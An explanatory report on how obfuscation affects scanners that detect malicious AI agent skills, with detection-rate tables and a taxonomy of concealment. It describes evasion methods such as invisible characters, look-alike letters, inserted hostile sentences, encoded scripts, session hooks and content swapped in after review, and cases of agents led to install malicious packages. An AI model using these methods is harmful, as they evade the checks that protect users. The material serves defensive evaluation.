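# Measuring how obfuscation affects the detection of malicious instructions and code

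## What malicious-content detectors read, and what obfuscation changes

Malicious-content detectors are programs that check whether a file, message or software package could do harm. Obfuscation means rewriting content or storing it differently to hide its purpose while keeping its effect. Malware authors have long obfuscated code. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser. Their spread has widened the problem because they act on ordinary prose as well as code, so a harmful instruction can now be a paragraph of English.

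How much obfuscation weakens a detector depends on which parts of the content the detector reads and whether those are the parts that later take effect. Agent skills are a good case to study because a single skill can combine prose, code and settings.

### The contents of an agent skill

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and settings, that an AI agent loads to do a task. Anthropic added the format to its coding agent in October 2025 and described it in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The format became an open standard that December, and coding agents from Google and OpenAI also support it.

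Under the Agent Skills standard, *Specification*, a skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. The file opens with settings called the frontmatter, which must name the skill and describe when to use it. The frontmatter may also list tools that the skill can use without further approval, though that field is experimental. The instructions follow as free-form text. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and images.

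An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it loads the name and description of every installed skill. When a user's request fits one of the descriptions, it loads that skill's full SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only if the task calls for them. Anthropic notes that the agent can also run a bundled script without loading the script's text into the model's context. A script can therefore act on a user's computer without the model reading any of it. This is risky because skills run locally with the user's own privileges, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes installation as involving minimal scrutiny.

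*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of malicious skills, matches each layer to a form of attack. The frontmatter can be used to abuse identity and permissions. The instructions can carry prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. The scripts can carry the same kinds of malicious code found in software packages. An attacker can also split the work between instructions that have the agent prepare a file and a script that uses the file to finish the harmful action. Each half need not look fully malicious to a reviewer who reads it alone.

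### How detectors reach a verdict

Invoice-sorter is a harmless skill invented as an example. Its SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to go through a folder of PDF invoices, install a common PDF library if the computer lacks one, and run a script. The script renames each invoice by date and supplier. For invoices in a foreign currency, it also fetches the day's rate from an exchange-rate service, authenticating with an access key stored on the user's computer.

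A static scanner checks files without running them, using rules, signatures or code analysis. The simplest rule is a text pattern, such as one that matches any command for reading a stored key. More elaborate analysis follows data through a program from where it enters to where it leaves. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* applies pattern rules to all files and data-flow analysis to Python files. A scanner of this type would probably report that invoice-sorter's script reads a credential and sends it to an outside address. That finding would be accurate, but it would be equally accurate for a script that steals credentials. Whether the skill passes depends on how severe the rules consider the finding. The advantage of static scanning is speed. *SkillsMetric* (2026), a study of where static analysis of skills stops working, reports a rate of more than 100 skills a second, compared with about one a second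 for review by a language model.

A language-model classifier uses a language model to classify content as malicious or benign. The model receives the skill's instructions and scripts together, with a prompt that sets out what to look for. Here it can connect the stored key with the exchange-rate service, identify currency conversion as part of sorting invoices, and classify the skill as benign. Text patterns worked for scripts in Liu and colleagues' search, but they added a language model because malicious directives in free-form prose vary too much in style and phrasing for patterns alone.

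Hybrid scanners combine static rules with a language model, and how they combine them affects what they miss. Some run the rules and the model side by side and pool the findings. Others use the model to review the rules' findings and discard false alarms, such as the credential warning about invoice-sorter. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which surveys several designs before presenting its own, describes one that screens every skill with lightweight checks, then sends suspicious skills to a model and high-risk cases to a jury of several models. A model that only filters findings cannot add one that the rules missed, and a skill that passes the lightweight checks never reaches the model. Judging findings one by one can also miss a malicious workflow whose steps are in different files.

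VirusTotal, a Google service, runs a submitted file past more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services and displays the label each engine gives, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. It is an aggregator, so the user has to decide how many detections are enough to call the file malicious. The engines rely largely on signatures of known malware and on heuristics, and they would most likely detect nothing in invoice-sorter packed into a ZIP file. In February 2026, VirusTotal extended Code Insight, its language-model analysis, to skill packages. Code Insight starts from SKILL.md, follows the references to scripts and other files, and summarises what the skill does. A "VirusTotal result" can therefore mean either a count of antivirus labels or a language model's summary, and anyone reporting a measurement should specify which.

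If the exchange-rate service that invoice-sorter uses belonged to somebody who collects access keys, the skill would be malicious even before any obfuscation. The script's structure would be unchanged, so the static rules would match exactly as before. The antivirus engines would still have no signature for it. The language model would have to decide from an unfamiliar web address whether the service is genuine.

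### Why detectors miss

A detector fails when it reads different content from what the agent or the interpreter (the program that executes a script) later acts on, or when it reads the same content but misclassifies its purpose.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a case of the first failure. No antivirus engine flagged a skill presented as a Yahoo Finance tool, whose archive held almost no code. To use the skill, however, its instructions required users to download and run a program from an outside source. Several engines detected that program when VirusTotal's analysts submitted it separately. They had missed the skill because its archive did not contain the malware.

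The same gap can exist within a package. A script may decode at run time what the scanner saw only in encoded form, or a model may receive text that a human reviewer's screen does not show. These techniques fall into several classes, in text, code and configuration, but all of them exploit a difference between what a scanner or reviewer sees in a package and what the computer runs or the model reads.

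The evidence that detectors misjudge purpose is mostly indirect. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents behave with malicious skills installed, also compared static scanners. The strongest scanner from outside the project flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. The study's likely but unproven explanation for the misses is that the harmful step was part of a normal helper workflow. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In one hybrid scanner, 109 skills that the static stage had blocked went through after the language model filtered the findings. Another detector recognised malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill contained no executable code to carry them out, even though an agent can follow instructions without a script.

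Guo and colleagues found that detectors have a similar weakness with skills that direct an agent to put biased or false content into its answers. Two detectors that use language models caught 87% and 93% of all malicious skills in the test, but only about a third of this type. Harmless skills also assign the agent a role and tell it how to respond. In the malicious ones, the instructions don't serve the task the skill advertises, but this can't be determined from any single line of the file.

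If a detector missed a sample because its input did not include the malicious content, normalisation (converting content to a standard readable form before the detector classifies it) or running the sample in an isolated environment may help. Decoding more of the file will change little if the detector received that content and classified it as harmless.

### Obfuscation and evasion effort

Much obfuscation relies on the first kind of failure. Encoding a command removes the words that a rule searches for, and the interpreter restores them later. But obfuscation can also make a sample easier to detect. *SkillsMetric* reports that static analysis does well on attacks that leave structural traces, such as unusual byte distributions, and Liu and colleagues included encoded and dynamically executed code among the 14 patterns they searched for. The same change may therefore hide a sample from one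 detector and expose it to another, so testers can expect detectors to catch some obfuscated versions more often than the plain ones.

Obfuscation is a property of the sample, so anyone who has the file can describe it without knowing who made it or how. Evasion effort is the attempts, time, money, skill or knowledge of the detector that the attacker needed to escape detection. One can be high while the other is low. An ordinary tool can wrap a script in several layers of encoding within seconds, while an attacker may go through hundreds of rejected drafts to find a plainly worded sentence that gets past a classifier.

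Real cases show how little a file reveals about the effort behind it. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to a single account on ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills written for the personal agent OpenClaw. The skills advertised many different uses but followed much the same pattern. In the Yahoo Finance example, anyone who opened SKILL.md could see what it asked for, although a later stage of the attack on Mac computers used an encoded script. The repetition suggests that each additional skill took its author little effort, but the files can't confirm this because they contain no record of hours worked or failed attempts. The amount of obfuscation in a file is therefore not proof of how determined or lazy the attacker was.

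### Recall, false positives and precision

Testers describe a detector's performance with a few rates. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are malicious. Guo and colleagues ran their detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, and their error counts for one detector of each type give these figures:

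| Detector | Malicious flagged (of 3,944) | Benign flagged (of 4,000) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static mode (static scanner) | 1,403 | 384 | 35.6% | 9.6% | 78.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (language-model classifier) | 3,417 | 620 | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode (hybrid scanner) | 3,880 | 937 | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% |
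| VirusTotal (multi-engine service) | 851 | 4 | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

The hybrid scanner's recall is 3,880/3,944, its false positive rate is 937/4,000, and its precision is 3,880/4,817, where 4,817 is the number of skills it flagged. Almost all the skills VirusTotal flagged were malicious, but it missed nearly four in five malicious skills.

The table does not rank detector types, because the results depend on which scanner represents each type and just as much on which samples are used. Another static scanner in the same test reached a recall of 84.0%, but it also flagged 2,542 of the 4,000 benign skills. Most of the malicious skills in the test came from a generator that the researchers built to cover many forms of attack. On the 703 malicious skills collected from real circulation, VirusTotal's recall was 87.9%, because most of them led to the sort of malware antivirus engines recognise.

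### Scanning at the scale of a marketplace

ClawHub began automatically scanning every published skill in February 2026, the same month VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious skills there. The Hacker News covered the announcement in *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). According to the procedure OpenClaw published, ClawHub packs each new skill into a ZIP file with fixed compression and timestamps, so that identical contents always produce an identical archive. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the archive, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal already has a Code Insight verdict for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the whole package for analysis.

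ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight labels benign, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills every day.

Approval therefore depends heavily on one language model's reading of the package. OpenClaw called the arrangement "not a silver bullet" and warned that a harmful instruction in natural language will not trigger a virus signature. The daily scan can pick up a verdict that has changed since the day before, but it is less clear how much it helps when the package stays the same and somebody replaces a file at an outside address mentioned in the instructions.

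The number of skills that need scanning has grown quickly. In its threat report for the first half of the year, the security company ESET (2026) counted 60,000 unique skills scanned by its systems in March and almost 900,000 by May. Over the same period, the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The malicious share fell from roughly 1% to a third of 1%, so wider scanning accounts for much of the rise in the malicious count. The suspicious and malicious counts come from ESET's own detectors, for which the report gives no error rates, and they would omit any skill disguised well enough to pass.

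ESET also found obfuscation or other nontransparent techniques in 31% of the skills it selected for closer analysis. That figure applies only to the selected skills, not to all 900,000 skills. ESET also notes that many of the behaviours it tags have legitimate uses.

A detector's precision falls when so few skills are malicious. Suppose 3,000 of 900,000 skills are malicious, and the hybrid scanner in the table keeps its recall and false positive rate. It would find about 2,950 of the malicious skills and flag some 210,000 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 80.5% to about 1.4%. The false positive rate across a whole marketplace may well differ, since Guo and colleagues drew their benign skills from the most downloaded on ClawHub. At the rate they measured, a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would remove nearly a quarter of its harmless ones.

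## Sorting concealment in text, code and configuration files

A recall figure averages over all the types of concealment in the test set. Suppose half the samples hide an instruction in invisible characters and half encode a script. A detector that catches every encoded script and no invisible instruction scores 50%, but that score doesn't show which type it missed. To measure recall for each type, evaluators can classify every sample by its concealment before running any detector. If they classify the samples afterwards, they may be tempted to define the classes to fit the results.

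Each class describes how someone altered the content to conceal it. Harm needs a separate label because the same technique can hide an attempt to steal an access key or a harmless joke. The difficulty of detecting each class is also graded separately.

### Text

An attacker can hide an instruction from human reviewers, for example in a markup comment, which browsers don't display, or in zero-width characters. The agent's model still receives the instruction. A static scanner that reads the raw file receives it too and can flag the unusual characters, though invisible characters inside a word will stop a simple text pattern from matching. A language-model classifier also receives the instruction unless the software that prepares its input removes it. Normalisation that removes zero-width characters restores broken-up words, but if it also removes comments, it deletes evidence that the agent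 will still read.

Look-alike characters change the stored text but not how it looks on screen. For example, an author can replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. A rule that searches for the Latin spelling will then miss the word. A language model receives an unfamiliar string but may well identify the word from its context. Scanners can check for words that mix alphabets, but this causes some false alarms on multilingual text.

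An attacker can hide a few hostile sentences in benign prose without using odd characters or making the instruction harder to read. Static rules check only the wording, so they miss a mildly worded request. A language-model classifier receives the whole passage but may mistake the hostile step for a normal part of a long procedure. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed was a near-copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines told the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's file to an outside server. Comparing the copy with the original would have revealed the addition at once, but a detector usually has only the copy.

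When the author writes the whole document around a false purpose but keeps the intended effect, even the contrast between the hostile sentence and its neighbours disappears. This removes the language model's best evidence, which is a mismatch between an instruction and the task the skill advertises. Static rules lose little because they had little evidence to begin with. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a case from outside the skill format. The security company Forever found a file of agent instructions on a customer's computer that passed for ordinary engineering guidelines and directed a coding agent to install a malicious package. The agent also changed its own settings, but the file still belongs to the text classes because that change happens when the attack runs.

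The line between a few sentences and a whole document can be hard to draw. Guo and colleagues put it at one to three sentences. Another test is to delete the hostile part. If a useful, harmless skill remains, the author inserted a few sentences into it. If the document no longer has a point, the author disguised the hostile part by giving the whole document a false purpose.

Hiding an instruction can also stop it from working. Guo and colleagues ran each skill they generated with a real coding agent and kept those whose intended behaviour they could confirm. They kept 89.7% of the candidates with a whole-document disguise, 74.3% of those with a few inserted sentences and 62.5% of those that used comments, invisible characters or look-alikes. They also kept samples where the agent noticed the injection and refused it, so these percentages are not attack success rates. Even so, they suggest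 that evaluators shouldn't assume a disguised instruction still works.

### Code

Encoding rewrites all or part of a script in another notation without changing what the script does. This hides the words that pattern rules search for, but it may add other static evidence. *SkillsMetric* scores skills in five stages. The first counts dangerous keywords, and the second compares the randomness and compressibility of the content with those of benign skills. An encoded script can lower the first score and raise the second. A language-model classifier detects the long unreadable string and the call that decodes it, but it may not be able to determine what the string contains.

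Malicious scripts also encode stolen data before sending it. This hides the data from anyone watching the network but leaves the script itself readable, so the sample counts as unencoded in a test of detectors that read files.

With dynamic execution, a program assembles or loads code while it runs and then executes it. The finished code doesn't appear in the file, but it has the same effect as if it did. Static analysis that follows data through a program can fail at this point because the destination has no fixed name. The language model can detect that something will run, but it may have to guess what.

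Liu and colleagues treat encoding and dynamic execution as one pattern, obfuscated code, which they found in 15 of their 157 confirmed skills. Encoded text passed straight to dynamic execution made up 61.1% of their findings for that pattern. It is still better to label the two separately, because a program can decode a string without executing it, and it can also assemble and run a readable command.

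Splitting divides an action among several functions or files, or between SKILL.md and a script. The action stays the same and every line may stay readable, but no single piece shows the whole action. A static scanner that examines files one by one misses the connection between them, and a language-model classifier can detect it only if all the pieces are in the same input.

Compiled programs fit none of these classes well. In December 2026, IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* covered a campaign, uncovered by the company AIR Security, in which attackers copied popular AI skills, kept them working and added malicious code in a compiled library. Three scanning services had passed one of the copies, which was still on a public registry in late November, and nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. Rules written for scripts and prose can match almost nothing in a compiled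 file. But developers compile programs for ordinary reasons, so it makes sense to record "compiled file" as a location and to add a class of concealment only if the file contains a further disguise.

### Configuration

Configuration can take effect even when there is no sentence for the model to read and no suspicious call in a script. The three places to check are manifests, permissions and session hooks.

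A manifest gives the agent's software a package's name, purpose and contents. In a skill, much of this information is in the frontmatter of SKILL.md. An attacker can change the declared purpose without changing the scripts or instructions. Detectors that compare declared with actual behaviour then no longer have a reliable baseline, and neither do language models that judge each step against the advertised task. *SkillsMetric* includes this comparison as one of its five stages but gives it the lowest weight, because honest authors also fill in these declarations inconsistently.

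Permissions determine which actions the agent may take without asking. A permission broader than the task needs doesn't change any command, but it removes the approval prompt where the user would have seen the command. A detector that reads only the scripts finds the command but can't determine that it will run without approval. The permission is in plain text, so only detectors that skip the settings miss this evidence.

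Session hooks are commands that the agent's software runs at set moments, such as when a session starts or just before the agent uses a tool. Concealment with hooks leaves the command unchanged but moves its trigger into a settings file. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection used hooks to monitor every action the agent took, send the results to outside servers and copy out the agent's memory when the session ended. A static scanner that doesn't parse settings files misses the trigger, and so does a language-model classifier that receives only SKILL.md and the scripts.

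A hook may be added during setup rather than shipped in the package. Guo and colleagues found a skill whose setup script wrote a hook into the agent's settings. Every new session then fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never called on the skill again. Because the evidence is in the script, the sample belongs under code, with persistence as its behaviour. It counts as concealed only if the script is also disguised. The same caution applies to any setting, since a hook that the description openly announces may be dangerous but isn't concealed.

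### Content absent at scan time

All the classes so far cover malicious content that is somewhere in the package. Content that is absent from the package needs a separate category. If a skill contains only an address, and the harmful instructions arrive from that address after the scan, no decoder can recover them. Counting this miss as a failure to withstand obfuscation would misidentify the cause, which is the limited scope of the scan.

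Pointers to malware would be a large category. Of the 703 malicious skills Guo and colleagues collected from real circulation, 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, and the prerequisite caused the harm. A test set of samples from real circulation can therefore consist mostly of such pointers.

A single campaign can move from one category to the other. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes attackers who stopped putting encoded malware in SKILL.md and instead hosted it on convincing copies of real websites, using more than 40 skills as lures. A drop in a scanner's recall after that switch would not mean that the attackers had found a better encoding.

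Sometimes the content is not yet malicious when it is scanned. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reported on a harmless skill that AIR built as a demonstration and that reached 26,000 agents by the company's own count. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, writes that the company changed the content behind the skill's link only after the skill passed review, and points out that the account comes from a firm that sells security products. The scanners could not have detected the later content, but they could have warned that the skill takes instructions from a page its owner can rewrite at any time. A fair test would score that warning separately.

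Malicious content can also arrive in a package update. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign, discovered by Zenity Labs, in which attackers published harmless clones of existing skills, waited for downloads to accumulate and then added instructions to steal credentials. A new scan of the changed package could read these instructions, which were absent from the first version. The label should therefore give the package version scanned and the date of the scan, and state whether the missing content was on an outside server or in a later release.

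An evaluator may also save a copy of the outside content and give it to the detector with the skill. The content is then no longer absent, so the result belongs with the other classes.

### Published taxonomies

Guo and colleagues label each malicious skill in MalSkillBench by attack vector, behaviour and insertion strategy. The attack vector is code injection, prompt injection or a mixture of the two. The behaviour is what the attack does. Nine of the 15 behaviours are actions on the computer, such as credential theft or ransomware, which either code or instructions can cause. The other six manipulate the agent's reasoning, for example by replacing its role or slanting its answers, and only prompt injection can deliver them. The insertion strategy is how the attacker places the malicious content in the skill, and each vector has its own set of strategies.

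| Attack vector | Behaviours | Insertion strategies | Cells |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Code injection | 9 | 4: new script file; function added to a script; code inside an existing function; code block in SKILL.md | 36 |
| Prompt injection | 15 | 3: full camouflage; partial injection; steganographic | 45 |
| Mixed | 9 | 3: download and execute; config and load; fetch and run | 27 |

The number of cells is the number of behaviours times the number of strategies, added up over the vectors:

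9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 36 + 45 + 27 = 108

The grid covers text concealment well, but its four code strategies specify only where the malicious code goes, not whether it is encoded or executed dynamically. Some of the samples may well be, since the generator drew on real malicious packages, but they aren't labeled for it. A detector's results on all 36 code cells would therefore not show how much encoding affects it. The grid also has no configuration vector, although Guo and colleagues count the frontmatter among the attack surfaces.

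*SkillsMetric* sorts 266 malicious samples into 16 types on three layers:

- Code level, 8 types and 209 samples: plaintext commands, encoded payloads, data exfiltration, steganography, RSA encryption, XOR encoding, remote scripts and binary execution.
- System level, 4 types and 37 samples: host destruction, persistence backdoors, manipulation of the environment and abuse of resources.
- Semantic level, 4 types and 20 samples: prompt injection, social engineering, split modules and supply-chain attacks.

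This list is easier to apply than a grid, but its types describe different properties. "Encoded payload" describes a disguise, "data exfiltration" a result and "remote script" a means of delivery. A script with an encoded payload that sends data to an outside server fits two types, and an evaluator would have to choose between them. Four of the 16 types (encoded payloads, steganography, RSA and XOR) are ways of disguising code, and they account for 104 samples, or 39%. Text is covered much less, with 12 samples of prompt injection, and the list doesn't distinguish between a hidden comment and a false purpose.

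The same term can refer to different kinds of concealment, which can mislead readers. In *SkillsMetric*, steganography is a code-level technique for embedding a payload. Guo and colleagues use "steganographic" for prose instructions hidden in comments, zero-width characters or look-alike characters. Detection rates for steganography under these two definitions would therefore measure different things.

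The next table shows where each class falls in these schemes and among the patterns Liu and colleagues used. The matches are approximate because none of the studies was designed to classify concealment alone.

| Class | Guo and colleagues | *SkillsMetric* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen characters or markup | Steganographic | No separate type | Hidden instructions |
| Look-alike characters | Steganographic | No separate type | No separate pattern |
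| A few hostile sentences | Partial injection | Prompt injection | Instruction override; behaviour manipulation |
| Whole document with a false purpose | Full camouflage | Prompt injection; social engineering | Instruction override; behaviour manipulation |
| Encoding | No separate strategy | Encoded payload; steganography; RSA; XOR | Obfuscated code |
| Dynamic execution | No separate strategy | No separate type | Obfuscated code |
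| Splitting | All three mixed strategies | Split module | No separate pattern |
| Manifests and permissions | No separate strategy | No separate type | Excessive permissions |
| Session hooks | No separate strategy | No separate type | No separate pattern |
| Absent at scan time | Some of download and execute, and of fetch and run | Remote script | Remote script execution |

Guo and colleagues' steganographic strategy takes up two rows because its techniques need different remedies. Comments have to be made visible, and look-alike characters have to be converted to the letters they imitate. Two of their mixed strategies also fit more than one category. If the instructions have the agent download a file that a bundled script then runs, the action is both split and partly outside the package.

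### Where the malicious content was

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities, each one instance of a malicious pattern, in the 157 skills they confirmed as malicious. They found 532 (84.2%) in SKILL.md, 8.5% in executable code, and the remaining 7.3% in configuration and other files.

They conclude that the main attack surface is natural language, but the counts don't quite show that, because SKILL.md can contain commands and code blocks as well as prose. Their four instruction-level patterns account for 209 of the 532 instances, and not all of those are necessarily in SKILL.md. The other 323 belong to patterns such as credential harvesting and remote script execution, and a scanner that applied its code rules to SKILL.md might recognise many of them. The 84.2% does show that a scanner that opens only the script files will miss most of this material.

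The figure also depends heavily on one publisher, who used a common template to produce 85 of the 157 skills and 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities. An equally prolific attacker who preferred scripts would have produced a different split. The configuration share may also be too low because the static search that selected candidates covered SKILL.md and scripts in Python, shell and JavaScript. A skill that was suspicious only in its settings file would probably not have reached the later stages.

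*SkillsMetric* claims the opposite, that malicious logic is typically in the accompanying scripts, but gives no count to support this. It makes the claim to explain why its survey of 138,133 real skills, which covered only SKILL.md, probably understates the risk. Liu and colleagues looked at confirmed cases, so their figure is the better guide, with the reservations above.

More recent data point the same way but are less conclusive than they seem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports figures that Ox Security gathered between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills Ox Security flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description), and none executed code at installation or import. Malicious software packages usually run when somebody installs or imports them, but a skill's scripts run when the agent uses them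 during a task, so the zero would be expected even if the scripts contained malicious code.

Concealment in the narrow sense of hidden instructions or obfuscated code was rare in Liu and colleagues' sample. They counted 16 instances of hidden instructions and 15 of obfuscated code, together about 5% of the 632 instances. But 115 of the 157 skills had features that their public descriptions didn't mention. Of these undocumented features, 47.2% were connections to network addresses, 18.4% were actions that waited for some condition, 11.0% were obfuscated code, and 6.7% were instructions in comments or markup.

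Evaluators should label a readable script that contacts an undisclosed address as plain code and note separately that the behaviour is undocumented. Malicious skills rarely document their malicious behaviour, so counting undocumented behaviour as obfuscation would put nearly all of them in the obfuscated group and leave almost no plain samples for comparison.

### Three examples

The following skills are invented and harmless. For each one, the evaluator checks whether the package contains the content in question, then which file it is in, then what the author did to it.

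The first skill tidies up chess notation. Its SKILL.md has three pages of sensible instructions, with one sentence in the middle that tells the agent to end every reply with a haiku. That sentence is written in ordinary characters, and the skill would work just as well without it. This example fits the category of a few out-of-place sentences in benign prose. A static scanner would find no unusual characters to report, and a language model would have to detect that haiku are unrelated to chess.

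The second skill runs a daily quiz. SKILL.md contains a web address and an instruction for the agent to fetch each day's question from it. The address is visible, and a scanner can reasonably report it, but scanning the package can't assess the questions because they aren't in it.

The third skill makes packing lists. Its settings file contains a session hook that runs a script at the start of every session, and the script stores the message "Take an umbrella" in encoded form. The skill's description mentions neither the hook nor the message. The evaluator should record the skill under both session hooks and encoding. A scanner that decodes the script but ignores the settings file would find the message but miss that it appears in every session. If the scanner reads the hook but can't decode the script, it would detect only that a script runs each time. When a detector misses this skill entirely,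 the evaluator can't tell from that result alone which disguise was responsible, and would need to test one version with the hook and a readable message, and another with the encoded message and no hook.

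## Assigning sophistication levels to samples

Two samples in the same class of concealment can differ greatly. One script may contain a single encoded line, while another wraps its code in several layers of encoding. To record these differences, an evaluator can give each malicious sample a sophistication level, a grade based on features of the sample itself. If the level measures something definite, the evaluator can then check whether recall falls as the level rises.

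Porcella, Wadhams and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication*, found that some researchers use "sophisticated" to mean technical complexity, while others use it to mean evasion, stealth or novelty. They define sophistication as the specialised knowledge and effort that went into developing the malware, but admit that they don't yet know how to measure this directly. A file's apparent complexity can be misleading, because an advanced sample may look simple if its author has defeated the usual analysis tools, and padding a crude sample with code that does nothing may make it look complex.

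### The three-level scale

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, a version of the study of 157 confirmed malicious skills discussed above, sort those skills into three levels. The criteria use three features:

- the number of different vulnerability patterns in the skill, out of the 13 that they found in confirmed skills;
- the presence of an evasion technique, which means either obfuscated code or hidden instructions;
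- the presence of shadow features, which are capabilities that a reader can't infer from the skill's public documentation.

To find shadow features, two of the researchers compared each skill's documentation with what the skill did when they ran it. They applied the label only when both independently judged that the documentation gave no hint of the capability.

| Level | Criteria | Skills | Share |
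|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1, basic | 1–2 patterns, no evasion technique and no shadow features | 25 | 15.9% |
| 2, intermediate | 3–4 patterns, or an evasion technique, or shadow features | 122 | 77.7% |
| 3, advanced | 5 or more patterns, and an evasion technique, and shadow features | 10 | 6.4% |

These criteria assign no level to a skill with five patterns, no evasion technique and no shadow features. It has too many patterns for Level 1 or 2 and lacks the other two features that Level 3 requires. The criteria also count some features more than once. Obfuscated code is one of the 13 patterns and one of the two evasion techniques, and can also count as a shadow feature, so a single encoded script can contribute to all three criteria.

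The level also depends on how finely the researchers divided their patterns. If they had counted encoding and dynamic execution as two patterns, some skills would have gained a pattern, and possibly a level, without any change to their files.

Level 2 covers a wide range of skills because a skill needs to meet only one of its three criteria. Only 25 of the 157 skills use an evasion technique. Ten of those are at Level 3 and none can be at Level 1, so the other 15 are at Level 2. The remaining 107 skills at Level 2 contain neither obfuscated code nor hidden instructions. Most qualify because they do something undocumented, such as running a readable script that contacts an undisclosed address. A detector's recall on Level 2 would therefore be a poor measure of how well it withstands obfuscation.

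Liu and colleagues describe the distribution as "middle-heavy". They compare it with browser extensions around 2012, about two years before advanced attackers began to target them, and conclude that defenders have limited time to prepare. But much of this shape comes from the broad criteria for Level 2, and the one publisher who dominates the sample adds to it. Levels 1 and 3 together contain only 35 skills, so at least 50 of that publisher's 85 skills must be at Level 2.

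### The figures offered as validation

To show that their thresholds are meaningful, Liu and colleagues compare the skills at each level:

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 2.80 | 4.01 | 7.30 |
| Average attack phases covered, out of 6 | 1.23 | 3.10 | 5.10 |
| Skills that both harvest credentials and send data out | 3.8% | 39.3% | 90.0% |
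| Skills with shadow features | 0% | 86.1% | 100% |
| Vulnerabilities rated critical or high | 71.4% | 66.2% | 60.3% |

The first row counts every instance of a pattern, so skills with at most two patterns can average 2.80 vulnerabilities. The first four rows would rise from level to level under almost any thresholds, because the level definitions raise the values. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that arbitrary thresholds would not produce such a consistent rise.

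Shadow features are the clearest case. Level 1 excludes them and Level 3 requires them, so the definitions guarantee that 0% of Level 1 skills and 100% of Level 3 skills have them. The definitions also guarantee that every Level 3 skill uses an evasion technique and no Level 1 skill does.

The number of patterns in a skill constrains how many attack phases it covers. Each pattern belongs to one of six phases, such as credential access or exfiltration. A Level 1 skill has at most two patterns, so it can't cover more than two phases. A Level 3 skill has at least five patterns, and no phase contains more than four, so it must cover at least two phases and will usually cover more.

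Counting patterns also makes combinations more likely. Suppose a skill had *k* patterns drawn at random from the 13. The chance that it contained both credential harvesting and external transmission would be:

*k*(*k* − 1) / (13 × 12)

By chance, the combination would appear in 1.3% of skills with two patterns and 12.8% of skills with five, so it would become ten times as common even if attackers never planned it. The real increase is steeper, and Liu and colleagues have separate evidence that the two patterns occur together more often than chance predicts across all 157 skills. However, that evidence doesn't depend on the sophistication levels.

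Only the share of vulnerabilities rated critical or high falls as sophistication rises. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the simplest attacks are the most severe. But the share can also fall because more sophisticated skills have additional, less severe vulnerabilities. If a skill's only vulnerability is critical, its share is 100%. With four additional medium-severity vulnerabilities, the share would be 20%, but the skill would be no less dangerous.

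The severity figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, which rates 71.8% of all vulnerabilities critical or high. A pooled share can't be higher than the share at every level. Perhaps the researchers averaged the shares for each skill.

The 3.8% at Level 1 is also inconsistent with a total of 25 skills, because one skill out of 25 is 4.0%, while one out of 26 is 3.8%. The average number of attack phases has the same problem. The study's totals leave 32 phases for Level 1, which is an average of 1.28 over 25 skills and 1.23 over 26. But the average number of vulnerabilities fits 25 skills exactly, so the table seems to mix two versions of the classification. The effect is small, but any published percentage with a small denominator can be checked quickly in this way.

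### One level for two very different skills

The scale combines what an attack does with how well it hides. Liu and colleagues follow earlier malware taxonomies in combining the two, reasoning that technical variety and evasion both reflect the attacker's investment. But measuring how obfuscation affects detection requires keeping the two separate, as a pair of invented skills can illustrate.

The skill Plant-waterer sends reminders to water the plants. It also contains a readable script that searches the disk for private folders, collects access keys, sends them to an outside address, overrides the agent's safety instructions and raises its own privileges. The documentation lists all of this. The skill has five patterns, no evasion technique and no shadow features, so it falls between the levels. If its author removed the outside address from the documentation, the skill would gain a shadow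 feature and enter Level 2.

Recipe-scaler adjusts recipes for the number of guests. Its one harmful function copies the user's saved recipes to an outside server. The author encoded that function twice and left it out of the documentation. The skill has two patterns (external transmission and obfuscated code), an evasion technique and a shadow feature. It is also at Level 2.

A detector that flags plant-waterer and misses recipe-scaler has a recall of 50% at Level 2, but a reader can't tell from that figure that the encoding made the difference.

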